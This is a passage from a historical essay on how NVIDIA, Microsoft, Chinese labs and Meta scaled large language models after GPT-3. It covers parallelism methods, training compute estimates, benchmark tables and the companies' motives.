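Four stages and eight microbatches waste 3/8 as much time as they use. With 32 microbatches, the waste drops to about 9%.

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues at NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft combined the methods in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). They used tensor parallelism inside each server, pipelining between servers, and data parallelism to run several copies of the whole arrangement. A badly chosen combination could halve the speed. Their best one, tested on a trillion-parameter model, reached 52% of the theoretical maximum speed of 3,072 GPUs. They measured only the speed, and estimated that a full training run would take three months.

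### ZeRO and Turing-NLG

Microsoft's own contribution was ZeRO, a method Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced to remove the duplication in data parallelism. When 64 GPUs each hold a full copy of a model, they also hold 64 identical sets of gradients and running averages. With ZeRO, each GPU keeps only a share of these and gets the rest from the others when it needs them.

For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needs 7.5 × 16 = 120 gigabytes on every GPU. If 64 GPUs share out the running averages and precise copies, which take up 12 of the 16 bytes, each needs

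7.5 × (4 + 12/64) ≈ 31 gigabytes.

Dividing the gradients among the chips as well reduces this to about 17 gigabytes, and dividing the parameters too reduces it to 1.9 gigabytes, but increases the traffic between chips by 50%.

Microsoft trained Turing-NLG with ZeRO and NVIDIA's tensor parallelism. According to Microsoft's *Turing-NLG*, the combination let 256 GPUs handle a batch size that would have taken 1,024 with NVIDIA's software alone. The developers copied NVIDIA's training settings to make the two models comparable. Both therefore trained for 300,000 steps, with 512 passages of 1,024 tokens in each step, or about 157 billion tokens in total. The usual formula gives Turing-NLG

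6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.57 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²² operations,

about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. Megatron-LM took half as much as Turing-NLG, which is roughly a week's work for its 512 GPUs at the speed NVIDIA reported.

Turing-NLG was therefore a poor measure of how much other labs were willing to spend. Google had already used two and a half times as much compute on T5 and seven times as much on Meena, though both models have fewer parameters than Turing-NLG. These figures support Gwern's critic on cost, since neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft needed a grand theory to justify training runs this small.

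Microsoft's software could handle much larger models than the company had trained. In a spring 2020 revision of the ZeRO paper, Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that their system could efficiently run models with 170 billion parameters, almost the size of GPT-3. They tested its speed on 400 GPUs but did not train such a model to completion. Training GPT-3 would have taken about eight months at the 15 quadrillion operations a second they reached with a somewhat smaller model. When OpenAI announced GPT-3, Microsoft had the code for a dense model of that size but had not given its researchers enough chips to train one in a reasonable time.

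### Megatron-Turing NLG

Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, described the joint model in detail. They allowed 20 bytes per parameter, four more than in the ZeRO calculation, because they also kept a precise copy of each gradient. The total is

(5.3 × 10¹¹) × 20 = 1.06 × 10¹³ bytes,

or 10.6 terabytes. The GPUs they used, NVIDIA's A100s, had 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it would take 133 of them just to hold these numbers. Smith and colleagues used 280 GPUs for each copy of the model. They divided its 105 layers into 35 pipeline stages of three layers and split each layer across the eight GPUs in a server. This put about 38 gigabytes on each GPU and left room for intermediate results. They also kept the precise copy of the parameters that DeepMind had left out, to its regret, when it trained Gopher.

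The model was trained on Selene, an NVIDIA supercomputer with 560 servers of eight GPUs each. Smith and colleagues timed a batch of 1,920 passages at 60.1 seconds on 280 servers and 44.4 seconds on 420. Using 50% more GPUs therefore made training only 35% faster. Pipelining explains part of the shortfall. The extra servers hold more copies of the model, so each copy gets fewer microbatches. If each microbatch is one passage, the number per copy falls from 240 to 160, and idle time rises from 14% to 21% of useful time.

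Training covered 270 billion tokens, which at those speeds would take between 35 and 48 days. The formula gives

6 × (5.3 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹¹) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ operations,

or 2.7 times GPT-3's compute and 1.7 times Gopher's. By the autumn of 2021, NVIDIA and Microsoft had therefore passed the test of using GPT-3's compute on one model. They did so well after OpenAI, since the training text includes web pages collected in January 2021, and Smith and colleagues cite the improvements that size had already brought as their reason for going further.

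NVIDIA and Microsoft's joint model beat GPT-3 on every test where they compared the two. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. In the few-shot tests, the prompt includes worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3, no examples | Megatron-Turing, no examples | GPT-3, few-shot | Megatron-Turing, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 76.6 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 60.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 84.8 |
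| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 45.5 | 47.9 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 70.2 | 73.0 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.9 | 80.2 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| PiQA (everyday physical tasks) | 81.0 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| ANLI, round 2 (does one statement follow from another) | 35.4 | 36.6 | 34.0 | 39.6 |

Apart from BoolQ, most of the gains are between one and three points, which is little for three times the parameters. Models trained specifically for BoolQ and RACE-h scored 91.4 on each. Gopher scored 71.6 on RACE-h, much higher than Megatron-Turing NLG, but the comparison is not fair because DeepMind used a different prompt format.

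The small gains make more sense in light of DeepMind's later finding, from the Chinchilla experiments, that developers had been training large models on too little text. Megatron-Turing NLG had about half a token of training text per parameter, while Chinchilla had 20. DeepMind's formula for loss gives

1.69 + 0.042 + 0.259 ≈ 1.99,

the same as for Gopher, which used much less compute, and barely below the 2.00 it gives for GPT-3. The formula is only a rough guide here, because DeepMind fitted it to models trained on its own data. But it suggests that the extra parameters reduced a penalty that was already small, while the larger penalty, for too little text, was slightly worse than GPT-3's. Smith and colleagues had also planned to reduce the size of the training adjustments gradually over 340 billion tokens. By stopping at 270 billion, they probably missed some of the fall in loss that comes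 at the end of a run.

### What NVIDIA stood to gain

NVIDIA earns money when other companies train large models, so it had a reason to build them whatever it thought about general intelligence. In a developer article, NVIDIA described Project Megatron as an effort to create the largest transformers and said it ran the experiments on its DGX SuperPOD, a supercomputer design it sells. When Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, NVIDIA promoted it as a model trained on NVIDIA's DGX-2 systems. Shoeybi and colleagues wrote that they wanted to provide the tools for the next step in a trend towards larger models.

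NVIDIA took the work seriously, though Gwern's critic had supposed it was an afterthought. *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA's web page about the project, says that training the largest language model has recently been the best way to advance the field. By 2021, Bryan Catanzaro, an NVIDIA vice-president who co-wrote the Megatron papers, was making larger claims. He called large language models "first steps towards generalized artificial intelligence" in NVIDIA's *Pushing Forward the Frontiers of Natural Language Processing*. That October, AIwire (2021) quoted him as saying that such a model had displayed "a general form of reasoning that we have never had before".

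Catanzaro may well have meant it, but the remark also served as advertising, and he made it after GPT-3. It is nearly impossible to separate NVIDIA's belief from its salesmanship, because both would lead it to train a record-breaking model, publish the method and urge others to go further. The amount of computing it committed is more informative. Selene had more than enough GPUs for the trillion-parameter run that Narayanan and colleagues had estimated would take three months, but NVIDIA and Microsoft settled for a model half that size and about six weeks of training. A company that saw scale as the route to general intelligence would have had good reason to do the longer run.

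Microsoft built Turing-NLG for practical reasons. The model came from Project Turing, a group that adapted deep learning for products such as Bing, Office and Xbox. Its developers had found that a bigger model trained on more varied text did better at many tasks and needed fewer labelled examples, which are expensive, to learn each one. They therefore argued that Microsoft should train one large model centrally and share it, instead of training a new model for every task. They published this argument in February 2020, three months before GPT-3, and justified scaling on business grounds alone, without any claim about general intelligence.

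### Kevin Scott's email

Microsoft had made its most important decision about scaling earlier. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, explained the reasons in *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), an email he sent to chief executive Satya Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019. Business Insider (2024) reported that the email became public on 30 April 2024 through the Justice Department's antitrust case against Google.

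Scott wrote that he had been dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce impressive game-playing programs, and that this had been a mistake. He became worried when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Scott could see the results in Google Search, where a measure of question answering had jumped by 10 percentage points, and in Gmail's sentence completion, which he called "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

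Scott's email is some evidence against Gwern's account of Google. A year before GPT-3, Scott, a rival executive with good reason to study Google closely, thought Google Brain and DeepMind stood out for "the scale of their ambition". But by scale he meant data centres, chips, networks and programming tools as well as the size of models. The model that alarmed him was a five-hundredth the size of GPT-3, and the benefits he listed were product features. He was also arguing for a large investment, which gave him a reason to make Google look formidable. The email is good evidence that Google had the means to scale language models, but little evidence of whether its leaders intended to go as far as OpenAI.

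Microsoft caught up on model size faster than Scott feared. Eight months after the email, it announced Turing-NLG, which has 50 times as many parameters as BERT-large, though Microsoft relied on NVIDIA's hardware and some of NVIDIA's code to build it.

### Microsoft's investment in OpenAI

In July 2019 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Nadella's reply in the email exchange suggests that he had already made up his mind and was using the email to persuade others. He called it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this" and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Confino (2024), a reporter at Fortune, placed the exchange earlier in the process, writing that it would ultimately start Microsoft's investment in AI.

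In January 2026 GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 further documents that had emerged from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The record is partial because Musk's side chose the documents to support his case, but it shows how much Microsoft's view had changed. In August 2017 a senior executive, Jason Zander, rejected OpenAI's request for computing power to train a video-game player because the cost made it "a non-starter". Early in 2018 Scott complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no sign of an imminent breakthrough towards general AI.

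By June 2019 Scott and Hood were asking Microsoft's board to approve the investment. In a memo discussed during his May 2026 testimony and reported by GeekWire, Scott warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" what Google had achieved with its training infrastructure. He thought that building a programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky because Microsoft lacked the experience and talent. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what infrastructure to build. Google already had this advantage.

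Hood pointed out that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from selling it computing power than from its capped share of the profits. Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI itself. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they thought its work on transformers and large language models was more promising than the alternatives. He gave this explanation years later, when the bet had clearly paid off. The 2019 documents are better evidence for the other motives, fear of Google and a wish to improve Azure, although Scott did write in his email that language models in particular had changed his mind.

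The claim that only OpenAI believed in scaling leaves out Microsoft's role in funding it. Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, committed $1 billion to OpenAI about a year before the forum discussion began, and Google's progress did much to persuade it. Within six months of the deal, the two companies had built their first joint AI supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft's leaders could provide the money and chips without sharing OpenAI's theory of intelligence.

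The arrangement also helps explain why Microsoft's own models stayed small until 2021. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. He described this as "outsourcing" much of the core development. When Microsoft did help build a model larger than GPT-3, the model was trained on NVIDIA's supercomputer. Judging Microsoft by Turing-NLG alone would miss its main commitment to scaling, which was its support for OpenAI.

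### The released code

OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3, so another lab that wanted to copy the model had to work out for itself how to split it across chips. Software from NVIDIA and Microsoft solved much of this problem. NVIDIA released the code for Megatron-LM in 2019, and Microsoft released DeepSpeed, a software library that includes ZeRO, on the day it announced Turing-NLG. Rajbhandari and colleagues wanted to "democratize" large models, and designed ZeRO so that researchers could train models with up to 13 billion parameters without having to split any layers. Narayanan and colleagues hoped their later version of Megatron would help other groups train large language models efficiently.

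Other groups soon used Megatron. EleutherAI combined it with DeepSpeed to build its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX, as did BigScience, an international research project, for BLOOM. The Israeli company AI21 Labs used Megatron for its Jurassic-1 models, and Meta used it for OPT-175B. A graduate student who had reproduced GPT-2 told a researcher that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money, though this was an exaggeration for anything as large as GPT-3. Sid Black, who helped build GPT-NeoX, found Megatron and DeepSpeed frustrating and slow to adapt, but he was glad to have them and said Megatron ran very fast.

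For anyone worried about richer labs joining the race, this software gave those labs more practical help than an essay praising OpenAI's strategy. But it didn't reduce the cost of the chips. Narayanan and colleagues calculated that training GPT-3 would take about 288 years on a single V100, NVIDIA's previous-generation GPU. EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX on GPUs that CoreWeave, then a new cloud company, provided for free, partly to test its own hardware.

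## PanGu-α and Wu Dao: the Chinese models

In 2020 Gwern treated Chinese labs as an unknown. The next year, Chinese organisations announced at least four language models with more parameters than GPT-3. Huawei and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory presented PanGu-α in April, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) presented Wu Dao 2.0 around the start of June. The server maker Inspur followed with Yuan 1.0 in October, and the search company Baidu with ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December.

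Chinese labs overtook OpenAI in parameter count within a year of GPT-3, but only Yuan 1.0 demonstrably came close to GPT-3 in training compute. PanGu-α probably used far less, and the developers of the other two models did not publish enough to work out how much they used.

### PanGu-α

*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described three dense models, with 2.6 billion, 13.1 billion and 207 billion parameters. Huawei trained them with Peking University and a start-up called Recurrent AI, using its own AI chip, the Ascend 910, and its own software, MindSpore.

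No public collection of Chinese text was big enough, so the PanGu-α team built one. They started with 80 terabytes of web pages, books, news and encyclopedias and kept 1.1 terabytes. They threw out advertisements, near-duplicates, pages with too few Chinese characters and any document containing more than three of 724 "sensitive" words. To choose between sets of cleaning rules, they trained a small model on the text each set produced and checked how well it predicted good-quality text.

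Storing the largest model took about 750 gigabytes, and a chip of the time held 30 to 40. The team used the same combination of methods as NVIDIA. They divided the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages and split each layer across eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips and sixteen copies filled the 2,048-chip cluster.

| Parameters | Text available for training | Final training loss | Perplexity on new text |
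|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 100 gigabytes | 2.64 | 19.33 |
| 13.1 billion | 100 gigabytes | 2.58 | 17.69 |
| 207 billion | 1 terabyte | 2.49 | 15.59 |

Bigger models did better, but their training data also differed. The new text used to test them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which made up 63% of the largest model's training mix and only 10% of the other two's. The largest model had therefore trained much more on the kind of text in the test.

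Zeng and colleagues reported task scores only for the two smaller models. With worked examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 on a set of factual questions, and the smaller one scored 33.8. The larger of the two was about three points better on average, but worse at judging whether one statement follows from another. Zeng and colleagues published samples from the 207-billion-parameter model and judged about 90% of its poems, summaries, dialogues and stories acceptable. Its longer answers were weaker. For example, when asked how to train a cat, it recommended brushing the cat's teeth and gave confused advice about washing its clothes.

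It is surprisingly hard to establish how much text the largest model was trained on. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study of 26 Chinese models by two political scientists, say the team stopped after 40 billion tokens. That gives

6 × (2.07 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 5.0 × 10²² operations,

or about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Inspur's researchers later published an estimate that implies nearly the same number of tokens. But the training schedule printed in the PanGu-α paper has 130,000 steps of 2,048 passages and another 130,000 steps of 1,024, with 1,024 tokens in each passage. Multiplied out, this comes to about 409 billion tokens and 5.1 × 10²³ operations, which would put PanGu-α well ahead of GPT-3.

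The lower figure, 40 billion tokens, is more likely. Zeng and colleagues called their models "under-trained" because the loss was still falling when they stopped, which would be an odd description if the model had processed more text than GPT-3, as the higher figure implies. The lower figure would mean about one training token for every five parameters, compared with nearly two tokens per parameter for GPT-3.

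Partway through the run, the team moved half of the chips to other experiments. Ding and Xiao cite the early stop as evidence that a lack of computing power held Chinese models back. They also cite Alibaba, which planned to train its 27-billion-parameter model PLUG for 120 days and stopped after 35. Huawei made its own chips, so its decision may also reflect how much it cared about finishing the model after showing that the hardware could run it.

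### Wu Dao

BAAI is a non-profit institute that opened in November 2018 with backing from China's science ministry and Beijing's city government. It brings together academics and leading figures from technology companies. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, led Wu Dao with a team of more than 100 people.

Wu Dao 1.0, from early 2021, was a family of four fairly small models for language, images and proteins. *Large Language Models for Chinese*, an early report on the family, said that its 2.6-billion-parameter language model, Wen Yuan, matched or exceeded GPT-3 on tasks in Chinese and English. By Ding and Xiao's figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as Wen Yuan. Huawei's team later compared Wen Yuan with a PanGu-α model of the same size. With examples in the prompt, the PanGu-α model did better on 14 of 16 Chinese tasks, which the team attributed to its more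 varied training text.

BAAI planned to enlarge Wen Yuan to 100 billion parameters by the end of 2021. In June it released a dense version with 11 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 198 billion.

Wu Dao 2.0 attracted far more attention because BAAI gave its size as 1.75 trillion parameters. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* pointed out that this was ten times as many as GPT-3. Coco Feng, in the South China Morning Post, called Wu Dao 2.0 the world's most sophisticated language model, and Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* called it the largest.

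According to Ding and Xiao, Wu Dao 2.0 was a series of models, though the press described it as one model that could write poems, draw pictures and predict the shapes of proteins. The series included CogView, an image generator; M6, a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua; and the second version of Wen Yuan. Their developers published papers on these models. The highest compute figure that Ding and Xiao list for any of them is CogView's 2.68 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of GPT-3's.

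No paper clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. The figures for its size and its 4.9 terabytes of training text and images, along with BAAI's claim of record results on nine international tests, come from announcements, press reports and interviews. BAAI did not publish how many tokens the model processed in training or how many parameters were active on each, so its training compute is unknown. A mixture-of-experts model's parameter count is a poor guide to its training compute. Alibaba, for example, enlarged M6 to 10 trillion parameters that October using less than 2% of GPT-3's compute.

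Tang gave the longest first-hand account in Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), a podcast interview that Tang seems to have recorded in 2021. Tang said the team had trained the largest models on a Sunway supercomputer, one of China's national machines. Tang said they had not compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 "because we cannot get the API", meaning OpenAI's paid access to GPT-3. Wu Dao was too expensive to host, so Chinese partner companies copied it onto hard disks and took it away.

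Tang added that in June the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters just to prove that it could, and had not trained it "until convergence", the point where further training stops helping. In April 2022 BAAI and its partners described BaGuaLu, a 14.5-trillion-parameter model on a Sunway machine, with software that could handle up to 174 trillion. This makes Tang's claim about the hardware believable. But training a huge model briefly is an engineering test, and a barely trained model of any size is of little use.

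### FastMoE

The best-documented part of the effort was the software. He, Qiu and colleagues (2021) explained in *FastMoE* that the only existing system for training very large mixture-of-experts models depended on Google's TPUs and software, which left out nearly everyone who used GPUs. They wrote a free replacement at Tsinghua and BAAI. With two lines of code, a programmer could replace the feed-forward networks in NVIDIA's Megatron with sets of experts.

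The number of tokens going to each expert changes from batch to batch, so GPUs running FastMoE first exchange counts of the tokens they will send, then allocate memory for them, and only then send the data. Each GPU processes an expert's tokens in a single batch, because processing them one by one would waste over 95% of its speed.

In their main test, He and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model with 96 experts in each layer, two of them active on each token, for 70 hours on eight GPUs. An ordinary model that did the same amount of arithmetic per token ran about three times faster, but the mixture-of-experts model still reached a lower loss in the same time. The software could not yet balance the load among experts, which Google had found essential.

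This was far short of 1.75 trillion parameters. Nearly a year later, *DeepSpeed-MoE* (2022), from Microsoft's rival project, noted that results from large-scale training with FastMoE were still not available. Tang also claimed on Eye on AI that FastMoE was much faster than Google's version and that the team already had its code when Google published first. The FastMoE paper supports neither claim. It compares FastMoE's speed with that of a simple program for a single GPU, and it presents the software as a response to Google's.

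### Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan

Inspur documented Yuan 1.0 much better. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reported a dense model with 245.7 billion parameters, trained on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs. Inspur filtered about 850 terabytes of web pages and other text down to 5 terabytes. It chose a wide network with relatively few layers because extra layers lengthen the pipeline and leave more GPUs idle.

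They put the training compute at 4,095 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3, and Ding and Xiao repeat the comparison as evidence that some Chinese models had surpassed GPT-3. The two numbers count different things. To save memory, Inspur's program recalculated intermediate results, as DeepMind's did for Gopher, and Wu and colleagues included the repeated work by using 8 in place of 6 in the usual formula. Without it, the total is

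6 × (2.457 × 10¹¹) × (1.8 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ operations,

or about 85% of GPT-3's. Yuan 1.0 still passes the test of using something near GPT-3's compute on one model, about 17 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

Wu and colleagues also pointed out that Yuan's final loss, 1.64, was lower than GPT-3's 1.73. This doesn't make Yuan the better model, because the two were predicting different text, in different languages, divided into different tokens. A small human test is slightly more informative. In 83 valid questionnaires, people trying to tell Yuan's poems, news and stories from human ones were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. But Wu and colleagues chose the examples themselves, and they noted that Yuan repeated itself in pieces of over 1,000 characters.

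Baidu had been developing its ERNIE models for years. The July 2021 version had 10 billion parameters, and its successor Titan, five months later, had 260 billion. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes training the model on NVIDIA GPUs at Baidu and Ascend chips at Peng Cheng Laboratory. It reports the best results to date on 68 sets of language tasks, although the model was "still in training".

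Sun and colleagues did not say how many tokens Titan had processed by then. Ding and Xiao give its training compute as about 3,634 petaflop/s-days in their text, but their table lists 4.2 × 10²² operations, about an eighth as much. The higher number is for GPT-3, not Titan, and comes from a passage where Sun and colleagues estimate how long GPT-3 would take to train on 2,048 of NVIDIA's older GPUs. To match GPT-3's compute, Titan would have needed about 200 billion tokens.

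| Model | Announced | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | probably 40 billion | 2,048 Ascend 910s, later 1,024 | 5.0 × 10²² | 0.16 |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion, sparse | unpublished | Sunway supercomputer | unknown | unknown |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 246 billion | 180 billion | 2,128 GPUs | 2.7 × 10²³ | 0.85 |
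| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | unpublished | NVIDIA V100s and Ascend 910s | unknown | unknown |

Chinese developers disagreed about sparse models much as Gwern and his critics had. Sun and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, no sparse model had performed better than dense ones. Wu and colleagues knew of no sparse model that anyone had used the way OpenAI used GPT-3, with at most a few examples in the prompt. The two teams' companies both built dense models while BAAI was publicising its trillions of parameters.

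### Who paid for the chips

Public laboratories supplied some of the computing power for Chinese models, whereas OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft. Ding and Xiao single out BAAI, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, which the provincial government founded with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. China had traditionally financed research through grants to individual projects. These laboratories instead gathered money, staff and machines in one place and often built the models themselves. Ding and Xiao compare this approach to "big science" and think it is better suited to models that cost so much to train.

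Companies benefited directly, because they could take part in very large projects without paying for all of the work. Baidu trained Titan partly on Peng Cheng's chips, and Alibaba joined BAAI's work on the Sunway supercomputer. This makes it harder to infer what Baidu's or Alibaba's leaders believed about scaling from the size of their models.

BAAI more clearly made scaling a priority. It had a large team, a supercomputer and plans for much bigger models, and Ding and Xiao describe it as China's most ambitious initiative explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence. In 2020 and 2021 it came closer than Google or DeepMind to declaring a bet on scaling like OpenAI's, but it did not train a dense language model anywhere near GPT-3's size.

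### What started the projects

Tang told Eye on AI that Wu Dao officially began in late September or early October 2020, four months after GPT-3. He said the idea of training a model on all the world's data went back to 2018. That may well be true, since Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT showed that year how useful such training could be. But BAAI provided the project's hundred people and supercomputer only after GPT-3. Tang's plan had three stages, the first of which was "we follow GPT-3 and follow DALL-E", OpenAI's image generator. In the later stages, the team hoped to match OpenAI and then to build the best models in the world.

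The other developers also credit OpenAI. Zeng and colleagues wrote that GPT-3 was available only through OpenAI's restricted service and had been trained mainly on English, so they proposed a very large Chinese model to support public research. Their training text includes web pages from as late as December 2020, so they almost certainly did not begin the main run before then. Wu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both open with GPT-3. *ERNIE 3.0* (2021), on Baidu's 10-billion-parameter model, credits both GPT-3 and Google's T5 with showing that larger models generalise better.

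Baidu had the strongest claim to an independent plan for scaling, because it had studied scaling in 2017 and had long been developing its ERNIE series. But it moved to hundreds of billions of parameters only after GPT-3. Its researchers accepted that size helped, but they thought that models trained only on text lacked common sense, so they also added a large database of facts to the training text.

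OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a service that people in China could not use, which gave the Chinese projects another motive. In an official 2021 video quoted by Ding and Xiao, a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. The expert compared developing them to an arms race and said BAAI had a duty to release its own. Jones had thought OpenAI was giving its rivals the evidence by letting outsiders use GPT-3. Developers in China could read about the results and see what others did with the model, and being shut out seems to have made them want their own.

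Commercial motives mattered too. Huawei's researchers stressed that PanGu-α ran on a fully domestic set of chips and software, which was good publicity for a company selling both. Inspur could use Yuan 1.0 to show customers what its servers could do. NVIDIA had a similar reason to train Megatron.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that essays by English-speaking outsiders played a part. In their paper, He and colleagues cite OpenAI's scaling laws to support their claim that increasing size is one of the simplest routes to better models. Their reference list includes GPT-3, GShard and Switch Transformer, but no essay or forum post. This is weak evidence on its own, because researchers seldom cite essays or forum posts even when they have read them. Tang's interview is better evidence, because Tang was talking informally, partly with Connor Leahy, a founder of EleutherAI who knew the English-language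 debate well. Tang spoke of following OpenAI and of learning from experts in America and Europe, and did not mention Gwern or any other essayist. Someone on these teams may still have read *The Scaling Hypothesis*, but OpenAI's papers had already given them a method, an idea of the gains to expect and a competitor to catch up with.

Chinese researchers still disagreed about scaling after these models were built. *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025) summarised an interview in which Zhu, a prominent AI researcher, argued that China should not copy the American focus on models that need vast amounts of data and computation. He wanted China to explore several routes to general intelligence at once, including models of human thought and learning from "small data".

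### The later record

By May 2022 Gwern had seen samples from PanGu, Wu Dao and CogView's successor and found them generally "underwhelming". He called China "overrated probably". He worried that Chinese research was going secret as part of an arms race, but expected government policy to damage the country's technology industry. He also suspected that much of China's mixture-of-experts work was worthless, and later added a note saying he had been right.

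Gwern's judgement of the 2021 models holds up well. PanGu-α was probably badly under-trained, BAAI never documented its largest model, and M6 used little compute despite its trillions of parameters. Gwern was also looking only two years ahead, and China progressed slowly in those years. MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* says that Chinese companies started late in catching up with ChatGPT because of heavy state regulation, and that the government did not approve the first eight models for public release until August 2023. The number of approved models later grew to 117.

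It was too pessimistic as a forecast of what Chinese labs could do. By late 2026 the strongest models with downloadable weights were Chinese, though the best American models, whose weights are private, were still some months ahead. DeepSeek, whose V4 release Ding covered in *ChinAI Newsletter* in April 2026, did not exist when BAAI announced Wu Dao, so its success is weak evidence of the earlier projects' quality. Alibaba and Huawei are more direct links to those projects. Alibaba built PLUG and M6 and later developed the open Qwen models. In June 2025 Peng, in *Recode China AI*, described Huawei's new Pangu, a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters that the company had trained on more than 6,000 of its own Ascend chips.

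## OPT-175B: Facebook's later start

Facebook trained its first language model on GPT-3's scale between November 2021 and January 2022, after DeepMind, Google, NVIDIA and Inspur had each trained one. The company, by then renamed Meta, published the model as OPT-175B in May 2022, two years after GPT-3. Its laboratory, Facebook AI Research (FAIR), had plenty of chips and skilled engineers. FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, was among the best-known critics of the idea that language models would lead to general intelligence. Of the large American labs, FAIR therefore best fits Gwern's claim that the labs did not believe in scaling.

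### BlenderBot and the sparse models

Facebook was keeping up with other labs when OpenAI announced GPT-3. A month earlier, Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) had introduced BlenderBot, the largest chatbot of its kind. It had 9.4 billion parameters, 3.6 times as many as Google's Meena, and Facebook let anyone download it.

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), who developed BlenderBot, accepted in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* that bigger models and more data gave better results. But they argued that a good chatbot also needed training conversations that taught it to show empathy, use knowledge and keep a consistent personality, as well as a good method for choosing its words. GPT-3 had about 19 times as many parameters as BlenderBot, and Facebook took a year and a half to start training a dense model of GPT-3's size.

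In December 2021 Facebook's researchers published a proper study of scaling. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale et al., 2021) called scaling up a "reliable way" to make language models more accurate. The researchers trained six dense models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and four mixture-of-experts models, from 15 billion to 1.1 trillion. They copied the sizes of the smaller GPT-3 models and trained every model on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had.

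They compared the two designs by estimating how much compute each needed to reach the same score. On text similar to the training data, dense models needed 8 to 16 times as much compute as sparse ones. On a wider range of tests, they needed about four times as much when the models were trained with little compute, and the gap shrank as the models grew. The sparse model with 1.1 trillion parameters still beat a dense model with 6.7 billion that took nearly as much compute to train. The sparse models did not have this advantage when the team trained the models further on particular tasks.

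The study easily passes the research test, but its models took far less compute to train than GPT-3. Artetxe and colleagues report 33 × 10²¹ operations for their largest dense model and 22 × 10²¹ for the 1.1-trillion-parameter model. By the same count, GPT-3 took 430 × 10²¹. Their ten models together took about 90 × 10²¹, a fifth of GPT-3's total.

### Training OPT-175B

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) aimed only to match GPT-3, and they largely copied its design and its size of 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 was hard to study through OpenAI's paid service, so Meta offered its own version to researchers for non-commercial use. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest.

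Several team members had done related work at Facebook, including Naman Goyal and Myle Ott, who had each worked on both BlenderBot and the sparse models. Susan Zhang, whom the paper credits with the initial planning, had earlier worked on scaling up reinforcement learning at OpenAI, according to the biography in Fu (2023), *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*. DeepMind also had a former OpenAI employee on staff when its scaling work began.

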